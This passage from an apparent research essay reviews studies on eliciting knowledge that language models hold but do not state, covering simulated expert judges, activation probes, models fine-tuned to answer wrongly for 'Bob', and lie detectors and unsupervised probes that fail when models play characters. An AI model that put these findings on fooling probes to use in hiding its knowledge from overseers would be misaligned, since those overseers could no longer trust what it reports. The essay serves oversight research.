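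The best model, Claude Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as that researcher 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would do so 77% of the time. The other models, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were not clearly better than chance. With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the ranking of the models means little, but the gap between the best model and the researchers is probably real.

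The models' mistakes suggest that a lack of knowledge is only part of the problem. Each proposal responded to a question, and the instructions told judges not to focus on how well it answered that question. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. Its overall score implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right, in which both proposals answered the same question. Guessing would get about half right, so a score that low suggests that the model was following a misleading cue. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from view, models did 17 percentage points better on those pairs. This is weak evidence, because the improvement amounts to only about three pairs, but it points to a fault that better elicitation might correct.

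More reasoning also helped Fable 5, which scored 48% when it reasoned briefly and 60% when it reasoned for as long as it could. If its judgment were limited to what a typical writer would say about a proposal, extra reasoning should make little difference. But none of the other models Baig and colleagues tested this way improved consistently.

The human judgments in the comparison also have weaknesses. The researchers had 90 minutes to assess 15 proposals, or six minutes each, followed by an hour of discussion. A LessWrong commenter on *TASTE* doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion. Before the discussions and the filtering, the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time.

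Two other benchmarks compare models with research that people later published. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the literature of four research areas up to 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals from them, and compared these with the papers that researchers in those areas published in 2026. The models proposed much the same tasks and methods as the researchers but rarely the same concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI rated the AI proposals less likely to succeed than the real papers, and gave the lowest ratings to those whose ideas appeared in no human paper.

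The missing-knowledge explanation would predict that last result, because a model has no reliable guide once it departs from its human sources. *IdeaTaste* similarly concludes that these are weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities. But the reviewers belonged to the same research communities, or at least shared their training, so they would also give a low rating to an idea that the whole field had wrongly dismissed.

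*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. Study design has rules, such as how to separate cause from coincidence, that textbooks explain and reviewers enforce. Whether a question is worth asking is much more a matter of opinion. Hall and Myers also point to broader analyses in which AI already exceeds a human expert baseline on "experimental research taste". The result of one experiment can guide the choice of the next, so a model can practise that skill using real results instead of someone's opinion.

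Models therefore seem to be weakest where only human opinion is available to correct them. This fits the explanation, but in those areas human opinion is also the only way to measure them.

### Matching a judge and being right

*TASTE* measures agreement with a researcher, which is different from being right about which proposal is better. A little algebra shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher independently picks it with probability r. Two researchers then agree if both are right or both are wrong:

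agreement = r² + (1 − r)²

An agreement rate of 77% gives an r of about 0.87. So a perfect judge, who always picks the better proposal, would match the labels only 87% of the time. A model that matches them 60% of the time would pick the better proposal about 64% of the time.

The calculation depends on the researchers making their mistakes independently, and they may not. If they all wrongly believe that a certain technique works, for example, they will agree on the wrong answer for every pair that involves it. A perfect judge would lose a mark on each of those pairs, while a model that had learned the same belief from the researchers' papers would gain one. At the level where a simulated judge would be most valuable, better judgment could therefore lower its score on such a benchmark.

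Training a model to raise its score would have the same problem, because the labels reward a human simulator at least as much as a good judge. Baig and colleagues saw a small version of this problem when they showed models examples of the researchers' earlier choices. The models often relied on simple rules about which techniques a particular researcher preferred.

In some tasks, the goal is to match people's judgments. How offensive a comment is, for example, depends entirely on how people take it. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) had 23 open models rate the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of work emails and the intimacy of tweets on five-point scales. They compared the spread of each model's ratings with the spread of ratings from different groups of people. Without a persona, the models' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated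 raters.

Occhipinti and colleagues then told the models to judge as a member of a particular group, such as Black women. The ratings moved closer to those of majority groups but further from those of the minority groups named in the prompt, especially for offensiveness. In the models trained to follow instructions, the average effect was close to zero because gains for some groups cancelled losses for others. One likely reason is that the models relied on stereotypes, since the prompt included a group label but no information about how people in that group rate comments.

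Information about the actual person works better. In an experiment with 32 trained annotators and 4,200 judgments, a model given an annotator's own explanations of earlier decisions predicted that annotator's judgments up to 9.9 percentage points more accurately than a model without them. The annotators who most often disagreed with the consensus were harder to predict.

The model does simulate a judge better this way, because it has evidence that a label can't provide. But it would copy the annotator's errors as faithfully as their insights. It also needs a record of past judgments, and no such record exists for a judge wiser than any human.

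### What could make a simulated judge better

An overseer who wants better judgments than people can give has to provide the model with a way to work them out, such as more time. Giving Allie a higher stated rating had failed to make it play like a master, but search then raised its rating by hundreds of points. Fable 5 also judged proposals better when it thought for longer. The model doesn't need a wiser character for this. It can produce work in a minute, spend an hour checking it, and may catch errors it missed the first time simply because it has had longer to look.

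More time helps only if the model can recognise a better answer when it reaches one. If it shares a misconception with the people who wrote its training data, an hour of thought may just produce a more elaborate defence of that misconception. New information is then more useful, and the model could get it by searching for recent news, running the program under review or testing a disputed technique in a small experiment. Baig and colleagues found that 23% of the disagreements they identified among their researchers came from differences over empirical matters, such as how well a technique would generalise. An experiment could settle some disagreements of this kind that another opinion couldn't.

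Training can help too, if the feedback comes from real outcomes instead of the people whose judgment the model is supposed to exceed. Developers could use forecasts that have since resolved, or old research proposals whose results are now known. They would still have to hope that good judgment on questions with late answers carries over to questions with none. They could test part of this by holding back the questions that took longest to resolve and checking whether training on the quicker ones improves the model's judgment on them.

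## Explanation three: the model knows more than it says, judged from its internal states

The hidden-knowledge explanation is that the model often already has the answer, but persona prompts fail to bring it out. More time and new information can help when a model lacks the answer.

The chess model Maia-2 showed a mild form of hidden knowledge when it imitated a novice, but stating a higher rating was enough to bring out the better moves. Hidden knowledge can explain why expert personas fail only if it goes beyond what the model says under its most capable persona. Most of the evidence comes from probes of models' internal states.

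### What a probe can show

To train a probe for correctness, researchers have a model read questions followed by right or wrong answers, and record its activations at one layer, usually at the last word. The activations are a long list of numbers. The researchers fit a weight for each number so that the weighted sum comes out high after right answers and low after wrong ones:

P(answer is correct) = σ(w · h + b)

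Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. The model doesn't change.

Researchers then test the probe on questions it did not learn from. They usually report the AUC, which is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen correct item above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.0.

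If a probe picks out right answers where the model gives wrong ones, the model's activations contain information that is missing from its answers. But the model may not use that information, and the probe may have found something that only correlates with correctness, such as question difficulty. In *Knowing Without Naming* (2026), probes on a model's activations predicted which questions it would get wrong with an AUC of 0.58 to 0.72. The failure rate of five other models on the same question predicted this better, with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.93, although it contains no information about the first model's internal state. So those probes mostly detected how hard a question is for models in general, which doesn't help a model answer it.

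### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Comparing several answers to the same question avoids this problem, because the difficulty is the same for all of them. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, build their definition of knowledge on such comparisons. They list plausible answers to a question and pair every right answer with every wrong one. The model's knowledge of the fact, K, is the share of pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score:

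K = pairs with the right answer scored higher / all pairs

The scores can come from the model's output probabilities or from its activations. A model has hidden knowledge if some score based on activations gives a clearly higher K than every score based on outputs.

One of their examples asks which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus from Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The candidates included two right answers (Volvo and Volvo Buses) and four wrong ones (BMW, BMW Group, BMW engines and Stellantis), which makes eight pairs. Gemma 2 9B ranked them as follows:

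| Source of the score | Top answer | Pairs ranked correctly | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of writing the answer | BMW | 3 of 8 | 0.375 |
| The same, adjusted for length | BMW | 2 of 8 | 0.25 |
| Probability of calling the answer true | BMW Group and Volvo Buses (tied) | 5 of 8 | 0.625 |
| Probe | Volvo Buses | 8 of 8 | 1 |

For the third score, P(True), the researchers show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is correct, and take the probability the model assigns to the word "True".

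Gekhman and colleagues did this for about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, using three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, had another language model grade them, and added the correct answer if it was missing. They trained the probe on separate questions, mostly ones the model could already answer, so that the probe would learn to recognise the model's knowledge instead of learning facts from the labels.

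The probe gave a higher K than any output score for every model and every type of question. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For example, if the best output score ranked half of the pairs correctly, a 40% gap would mean that the probe ranked 70% correctly. P(True) was always the best output score, so the models were better at judging answers than at producing them.

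The comparison somewhat favours the probe. The definition requires the probe to beat every possible output score, but the study compared it with only three. A better way of asking the model to judge its answers might close part of the gap. The probe also learned from labelled examples, which the output scores did not use. It could have learned that a major record label is more often the right answer than an obscure one, although Gekhman and colleagues chose types of question whose answers are hard to guess.

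### Right answers that never came up

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Yet for 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it. The share was 7.2% when counting only questions where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1%.

Some of these cases may be luck. The 9% is about one in six of the questions with no correct sample, and a random ranking would put the right answer first that often if each question had five wrong candidates. The Volvo question had four, though questions about spouses or authors probably had many more. The training examples, however, should have made this result less likely. Their right answers were the model's own first choices and their wrong ones came from more random sampling, so a probe could have learned the shortcut of favouring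 answers the model was likely to give.

Gekhman and colleagues also used the probe to choose among the sampled answers. The models' ordinary answers were right 21.2% of the time. Choosing the most probable of the 1,000 samples raised this to 22.3%, and choosing the one with the highest probe score raised it to 23.7%. If the samples had always included the correct answer, choosing by probe score would have reached 32.0%. Much of this hidden knowledge is therefore an ability to recognise correct answers that the model can't generate.

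An inability to produce the right answer is a poor explanation for the persona results on exam questions. MMLU and GPQA always include the right answer among the options, so the model only has to recognise it. The inability could matter more in open-ended work, such as finding an objection to a research plan.

### Models trained to give Bob wrong answers

In earlier work, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) deliberately created a gap between what a model knows and what it says. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, they fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when "Bob" appeared. In the addition task, for example, the model had to accept a sum for Bob only if its first digit was one too high. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 tasks, producing 96 "quirky" models.

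Mallen and colleagues trained probes only on prompts that mentioned Alice, then applied them to prompts that mentioned Bob. In Alice's prompts, the correct answer and the answer the model is about to give are the same, so a probe could have learned to detect either. When the model answered wrongly for Bob, probes on the middle layers mostly still gave the correct answer, while probes on later layers sometimes copied the model's output. The same ambiguity exists between a direct translator and a human simulator, and here the middle-layer probes mostly behaved like a direct translator.

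To measure success, they used

share of gap recovered = (probe AUC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

where the floor comes from a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers and the ceiling from one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap. When it learned only from the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and faced the hardest quarter of Bob's, it still recovered 75%, with an AUC of 0.79 between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

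So a character who gives wrong answers can hide a model's knowledge without erasing it, which fits the results with toddler personas. But fine-tuning had taught these models both sets of answers, and mentioning Alice was enough to get the right ones. The experiment doesn't show that a model can contain knowledge that none of its characters express.

### A correct verdict behind a misplaced threshold

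Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, studied a model whose written answers gave no sign that it could tell valid conclusions from invalid ones. They showed Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, a set of premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions did. The rest had been made invalid by a single change, such as an added "not". The model answered YES every time, so it was right exactly half the time.

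A probe on the model's activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96, even on argument structures left out of the probe's training. This looks like hidden knowledge, but Villuri and colleagues also checked the output margin, which is the model's score for YES minus its score for NO just before it answers. The model answers YES whenever the margin is above zero.

A model's margin can separate valid conclusions from invalid ones even when its answers are no better than chance. Suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 5 and 4, and two invalid ones have margins of 3 and 2. All four margins are above zero, so the model answers YES each time and gets half of them right. Yet every valid conclusion has a higher margin than every invalid one, so the AUC of the margin is 1.0. Moving the threshold from 0 to 3.5 would make all four answers correct.

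The real margins had an AUC of 0.89 and averaged 4.6 standard deviations above the threshold. Villuri and colleagues fitted a new threshold on 29 of the 30 argument structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Splitting the margins at their median worked equally well, which requires knowing only that half the conclusions are valid.

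Putting four worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy to 81.4% in much the same way. The average margin dropped almost exactly to the threshold, while the order of the conclusions stayed largely the same. The probe classified 89.8% of the conclusions correctly. Changing the threshold alone would therefore close 31 of the roughly 40 points between the model's accuracy and the probe's.

The effect also appeared with other prompts. Across five models and 90 combinations of wording, answer words and option order, accuracy fell steadily as the margins moved away from the threshold (rank correlation −0.93), while the quality of the ranking varied much less.

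A persona could also move the threshold. A model playing a stern logician might answer NO more often than one playing a friendly assistant, and so score higher or lower, with no change in what it can tell apart. In multiple-choice tests, a bias towards one letter is equivalent to a misplaced threshold. Such a bias may have pulled a model below chance in the study by Hu and colleagues. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025), probes for the correct option consistently beat the models' own answers, but a letter bias could account for some of that advantage.

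### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

When a model's answers are no better than guesses, Villuri and colleagues use the margin and the probe together to distinguish three cases:

| Case | Output margin | Probe | What would recover the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | Well above chance | Well above chance | A new threshold or worked examples |
| Concealed | Near chance | Well above chance | Access to the activations |
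| Absent | Near chance | Near chance | Neither of these |

In the last case, longer reasoning might still let the model work out an answer that its activations do not yet contain.

Most real results fall between these cases. The AUCs below come from the logic task and from a second task, in which the model judges a claim about where an ant ends up after a series of moves on a grid. Each false endpoint is the true endpoint of some other path, so the claim alone doesn't reveal that it is false.

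| Task and model size | Output margin | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Logic, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| Logic, 4 billion | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| Logic, 8 billion | 0.980 | 0.989 |
| Paths of 2–3 moves, 0.6 billion | 0.587 | 0.704 |
| Paths of 4–6 moves, 0.6 billion | 0.538 | 0.581 |

On the logic task, the concealed part shrank to about a hundredth in the larger models. The largest model still answered only 84.8% of the questions correctly, mainly because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. On the short paths the probe had a clear advantage over the margin, while on the longer paths there was almost nothing for it to find. Concealment may therefore be more common in tasks that a model can only partly do.

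Villuri and colleagues also had models write their own conclusions, which is closer to how most probing studies work. They found that ten visible features of the text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness as well as the probes did. With careful marking, these features reached an AUC of 0.95 for the 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.82 for the probe. The models' wrong answers were mostly fragments, which a reader could often spot at a glance.

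A similar problem inflated the logic result. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe could still separate valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.82, because some of the altered conclusions are implausible on their own. But when the alteration only swapped who did what to whom, removing the premises cut the AUC from 0.92 to 0.59, so in those cases the probe did depend on whether the conclusion followed from the premises.

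These criticisms apply only partly to the 40% gap. K needs no threshold because it compares answers with each other, and P(True) already plays much the same role as the output margin. Visible features are also a less likely explanation when the answers are short names. It is still unclear whether P(True) was the best measure available from the outputs. In *Knowing Without Naming*, P(True) predicted a model's failures better than the probe did, with an AUC of 0.72 to 0.84, so a probe is not always better.

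### Whose belief does a probe read?

Training a probe usually requires labels, and on the questions that matter most for oversight nobody can supply them. Some researchers have therefore tried to find knowledge from its logical structure alone. In a method called contrast-consistent search, they give the model each question twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and look for a probe that minimises

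loss = [p(yes) + p(no) − 1]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, and the second is zero when either probability is zero. A probe that detects the truth makes both terms zero.

Unfortunately, a probe that detects anything else about the question also has a loss of zero. Suppose a character called Alice has an opinion on every question. A probe that gives her answer a probability of 1 and the other answer 0 would have zero loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove this for any yes-or-no property, however irrelevant.

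Farquhar and colleagues also showed that this happens in practice. They gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, a set of film reviews and introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies. For each review, they stated Alice's opinion, which they had chosen at random. Probes trained without labels predicted her opinion accurately but did badly at telling whether the review was positive. They point out that the probes may only have detected whether the same word appeared twice.

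That can't explain the result of a second experiment, in which Alice sorted texts by topic and always answered wrongly about companies because she disliked capitalism. She had not yet given an opinion on the text in question. The probes from contrast-consistent search differed only in their random starting points, yet almost half of them still predicted her wrong answer for companies while doing well on other topics.

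Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a wider range of methods on base models, some using no labels and others learning from an easy labelled task. When a character in the prompt agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation or a change of tense reduced accuracy much less. When judging whether political statements were true, almost every method gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth.

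The methods also failed to recognise questions without a factual answer, and were often as confident about political opinions as about arithmetic. Canavan and colleagues report in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) that one method marked every liberal opinion as correct. These methods seem to find whatever is most prominent in the activations, whether or not it is the truth.

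Labels help, but many labelled probes also fail when the model plays a character. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had three models play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They placed the character's false answer and the assistant's true answer after the same persona prompt, so that a probe could not succeed by recognising the prompt. For Llama 3.3 70B, the AUC of one existing probe fell from 0.90 to 0.33, well below chance. Further tests suggested that many such probes track whether an answer follows instructions or is likely in context. Honest answers usually have both properties, but when the model is told to play a flat-earther, the false answer has them instead.

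Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a simple probe on data that included instructions to answer falsely. The probe scored 0.976 with the same persona prompts, so the truth was still easy to detect while the model played someone who denied it.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) examined how much different ways of creating a character change what a model treats as true. The characters included historical figures such as Darwin, who accepted some claims that are now known to be false. On a scale where 0 is the probe's average score for false statements and 1 is its average for true ones, training Llama on a character's answers raised the score of such claims by only 0.05. A more thorough kind of character training raised it by 0.12. The largest change, 0.28, came from training on narrow but harmful material, such as bad medical advice,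 which can make a model broadly malicious. After this training, the scores that changed most were those of falsehoods about historical atrocities.

Prompting produced convincing characters but barely changed what the probe detected. If a prompt can't make the model treat a falsehood as true, it probably can't add knowledge either.

All of this concerns characters who know less than the assistant. Von Klinski and colleagues wanted to know whether probes could recover what the model demonstrably knew, so they discarded questions that the default assistant got wrong. On the remaining questions, the truth and the assistant's normal answer are the same, so their probe might detect either one.

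### How much of the gap is left

For checking logical arguments, setting the right threshold closes most of the gap, with the 4-billion-parameter model answering 93.2% of the questions correctly and the probe 95.0%. For recalling obscure facts, using the probe to choose among sampled answers added 2.5 points to the models' ordinary accuracy. These gains are about the size of the persona effects that the smaller benchmark studies could easily have missed. The gain in factual recall could reach about 11 points if some other method put the right answer among the candidates.

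None of these studies compared a probe with an expert persona on the same questions, so the elicitation gap remains unmeasured. Farquhar and colleagues came closest, using TruthfulQA and the "Professor Smith" prompt that had made GPT-3 more truthful. The prompt made their unsupervised probes on Chinchilla more accurate, but so did its instructions without the professor. Farquhar and colleagues didn't compare the probes with the model's own answers as the professor.

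The threshold finding does not refute the hidden-knowledge explanation. Elicitation includes prompting, so a model that goes from 50% to 81% with four worked examples had knowledge that its default answers didn't show. If an expert persona left the model at 50%, there would be a 31-point elicitation gap that could be closed without a probe. But the persona might move the threshold as effectively as the examples do, and no one has checked. The models in these studies also had at most 70 billion parameters, and the concealed part of the gap was smaller in larger models, at least on the logic task.

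### When the simulated judge is wrong and the model is right

Even a small average gap could matter for oversight if it is concentrated in cases that people get wrong. Suppose a model can detect 90% of the bugs in a set of programs and correctly predicts that a good human reviewer would notice 60%. An overseer who asks the model what the reviewer would say will learn of only 60% of the bugs. Simulating the reviewer more accurately would not help, because an accurate simulation also leaves out the bugs the reviewer would miss.

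In that situation it would be better to ask the model directly whether the program has a bug. If the model's own answers are also unreliable, a probe could serve as a second opinion. Mallen and colleagues note that the probe need not be more accurate than the model to be useful in this way, as long as it makes different mistakes.

In the logic results, the 4-billion-parameter model got 82 of the 1,200 conclusions wrong, and the probe got about 52 of those right. The probe also got about 30 conclusions wrong that the model got right. An overseer who checked only the conclusions where the two disagreed would therefore look at about 82, or 7% of the total, and catch nearly two-thirds of the model's errors.

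This works only if the probe detects the truth on questions that nobody can label. In the study by Canavan and colleagues, a probe trained on simple comparisons of numbers could distinguish safe computer commands from malicious ones with an encouraging AUC of 0.87 in a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.67 in an 8-billion-parameter model. Without labels for the real task, an overseer could not tell whether the probe was working well or poorly, and Canavan and colleagues warn that such a method may fail without anyone noticing.

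One partial check is to try the probe on questions that people have no opinion about. A probe that detects what people believe should be uncertain there, while one that detects the model's own verdict can be confident. An overseer could choose a probe this way and then use it on a case like the hacked camera, where a person watching would be sure that the diamond was safe. The overseer would still be assuming that the probe detects the same thing in both situations.

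## What other ways of asking recover, and what that says about personas

A prompt can bring out knowledge that an expert persona misses, so even if no persona reaches some of what a model knows, another kind of prompt might. If only personas fail, an overseer can look for a better prompt, but if every prompt fails, the overseer needs to access the model's internals or train it further.

The evidence that personas fail is much stronger than the evidence for the broader claim. Persona experiments found little gain in accuracy, while several studies from 2026 show that models recall many more facts when they get different cues or time to think. The 2026 studies also count against the broader claim, at least for facts, because most of their methods are prompts. The main support for the broader claim comes from probing. In *Inside-Out*, a probe sometimes ranked a correct answer first even though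 the model never gave it in 1,000 samples. But all those samples came from repeating the same question, and a different question might have produced the answer.

### Stored facts that a question misses

A model can answer a question wrongly because it never learned the fact or because it learned the fact but can't recall it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two by testing 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

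To test storage, they gave the model the text in which the fact had probably appeared in training. This was the start of a Wikipedia article, cut off just before the answer. The model either continued the text or answered a question about it. To test recall, they asked the model questions without showing it the article. Two direct questions followed the order of the original sentence, and two reversed it. For example, one article says that the band Love and Money was formed by three former members of Friends Again and the bassist Bobby Paterson. The direct questions ask for the bassist, and the reversed ones ask for the band.

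The models answered each question eight times and passed if more than half of the gradable answers were right. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either storage test without thinking, which here means writing out intermediate text before answering. It counted as recalled only if the model passed all four recall questions. The table gives percentages of all the facts:

| Model | Stored | Recalled directly | Recalled only with thinking | Stored but not recalled |
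|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall roughly a quarter and GPT-5 roughly a third. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that the model had not recalled directly, but less than 20% of the facts that failed the storage tests.

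Rare facts were much harder to recall than to store. Gemini 3 Pro stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of pages and 99.5% from the most-visited fifth. It directly recalled 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored and 84.6% of the popular ones.

The gap between storage and recall comes partly from how they are defined, because passing one test out of two is easier than passing four out of four. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing any question of either kind would appear to store 99% of the facts and recall only 66%. Real results are not independent, and rephrasing a question made no significant difference, but reversing it did. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it stored and both reversed questions for 74%. Together with the table, these figures imply that it failed in both directions on only about 8% of stored facts. For most of the stored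 facts it failed to recall, GPT-5 could therefore answer a plain question asked in the other direction.

### Oasis at the Boardwalk

In an example from Calderon and colleagues, a model may know that Oasis played their first gig at a club called the Boardwalk, yet fail to name the band when asked which well-known band made its debut there. Researchers call this failure the reversal curse, and many took it to mean that the model had learned the link in only one direction.

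A model that fails on this question might still write "the Boardwalk" when given a passage about the early days of Oasis that stops just before the venue's name. That would show that it stores the fact. It might also pick the right band from a list of four. In multiple-choice tests, most of the models did no worse on reversed questions than on direct ones, so they could recognise an answer that they had failed to produce.

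Thinking could help in a different way, by leading the model to the band's name. The model might write that the Boardwalk was a club in Manchester and then list bands from the city. Once it has written "Oasis", it can recall the fact in the direction it learned, from the band to its first gig.

Thinking might produce the right answer in less interesting ways. It might only make the answers more varied, so that a model that was wrong in all eight attempts now gives Oasis as the answer in two. This doesn't fit the models trained to think, which became more consistently correct. A model might also deduce the answer from the fact that the Boardwalk hosted new Manchester bands. Calderon and colleagues consider deduction unlikely to explain most of the gains, because the questions need only one step and thinking mainly recovered facts that the model had stored. Deduction is still possible, since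 a model that stores one fact about Oasis probably stores others it could reason from.

By comparison, "You are a world-class expert on British pop music" narrows the subject only slightly, and the name of the club is still the only real clue. "You are the biographer of Oasis" would work much better because it contains the answer.

### Time and related facts

Thinking gives a model both extra computation and some text to work from. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) separated the two effects by replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. The filler has no useful content, yet it raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of factual questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. With its real reasoning, the model scored 27.9% and 56.9%.

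So when the model had one attempt at each question, meaningless text provided most of the benefit. A single "Let me think." helped less, so switching the model into its thinking mode can't explain the whole effect. Adding more filler eventually stopped helping, and on the first set of questions, performance fell once the filler exceeded about 2,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes one by one). Over repeated attempts, filler never fully matched real reasoning.

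The rest of the benefit came from related facts. With thinking turned off, the model wrongly named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly reached Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues then turned thinking off again and put the first nine kings in the prompt, and the model still answered correctly. With filler of similar length instead, it named the seventh king. The model also did better with facts than with filler across the two full sets of questions.

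One weakness of this way of remembering is that the model may invent the facts it uses as cues. On the first set of questions, 41.4% of answers were right when every fact in the reasoning was correct, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Hard questions probably cause both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question.

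### What a persona leaves out

A persona changes the model's guess about who is writing, and so the weights in the sum over possible writers. The recall studies suggest that a model's access to a fact depends more on the other text in its context than on who seems to be writing. Many writers could know where Oasis first played, but a prompt that makes all of them more likely still doesn't mention Manchester or Oasis.

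A persona also comes too early in the prompt. These models read text in order, so they process a persona placed before the question before they reach the question itself. The filler in *Thinking to Recall* came after the question, where the model could use the extra steps to search for the answer. The persona's early position may be why longer expert personas didn't help on MMLU in the study by Hu and colleagues.

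Hu and colleagues also tried to keep only the useful part of a persona. Their method has a model answer questions with and without one, judge which answer is better, and learn from the persona's answer when that one is better. In other cases, a switch returns the model to its ordinary behaviour. The method improved the model's style and its refusal of harmful requests, but on knowledge questions it only preserved the accuracy the model had without a persona.

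Still, neither recall study tested an expert persona, so the claim that personas don't recover these facts combines results from different experiments. The persona benchmarks were also mostly multiple-choice. An expert persona could conceivably help more with open questions, although how recall works gives little reason to expect this.

It also matters whether the model already thinks before it answers. Basil and colleagues tested expert personas on models such as o4-mini, which reason at length with or without a persona. Such a model's default answer already includes the gain from thinking, so that gain isn't evidence of what personas miss. For GPT-5, the stored facts it still couldn't recall would be the 12% in the last column of the table, rather than the third it fails to recall without thinking.

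### Training as a way of asking

Telling a model to think doesn't always make it think in a way that helps. When Calderon and colleagues prompted Gemma 3 models to reason step by step, the larger ones became more likely to give the right answer at least once over repeated attempts, but they gave it less consistently. The models trained to think improved on both measures. They came from different model families, though, so the training may not fully explain the difference.

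Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, compared the effects of prompting and training on the same model. Adding "think step-by-step" to trivia questions raised the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, which already reasons by default, from 60.1% to 61.2%. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on other questions from the same collection, TriviaQA, rewarding correct final answers. This raised its accuracy to 70.0% without the extra instruction.

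The evidence suggests that training drew out knowledge the model already had, though it may have taught the model new trivia instead. The reward only strengthened answers that the model had come up with itself, and accuracy also rose on questions from Google searches (from 30.7% to 34.9%) and on questions that combine two facts (from 25.5% to 27.6%). On a harder set it rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%, which could be chance. The model's reasoning didn't look much better after training, and often it just reached the right answer sooner. This suggests that a person reading good and bad attempts would struggle to put what training changed into an instruction.

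### Learning from a weaker teacher

The trivia training needed an answer key, but in oversight the available labels may come from people who are often wrong. Researchers study a stand-in for this problem by training a strong model on a weak model's labels. If the strong model becomes more accurate than the weak one, they call the result weak-to-strong generalization.

OpenAI researchers introduced the idea in 2023. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, measure success as

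performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling is what the strong model achieves after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks when its teacher was roughly as capable as GPT-2. It could have learned to reproduce the teacher's mistakes, as a human simulator would. Burns and colleagues suggest that strong models do better because the labels mainly show them which task to do, and they already know how to do it. When training also rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels, the median recovery with the weakest teacher rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. But students usually recovered only about 10% of the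 gap when predicting which chatbot reply people would prefer.

If the labels work by drawing on existing knowledge, they should fail on a student that hasn't learned much yet. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using labels for helpful and harmless replies on hundreds of versions of two base models saved throughout training. Early versions failed to beat the teacher. Later ones beat it, but the gains then levelled off, which Yao and colleagues attribute to the teacher's errors. Success also correlated closely with how well a probe could read the relevant concept from the student's activations. This could be because both improve with more training, although the probe predicted success better than a standard measure of training progress did.

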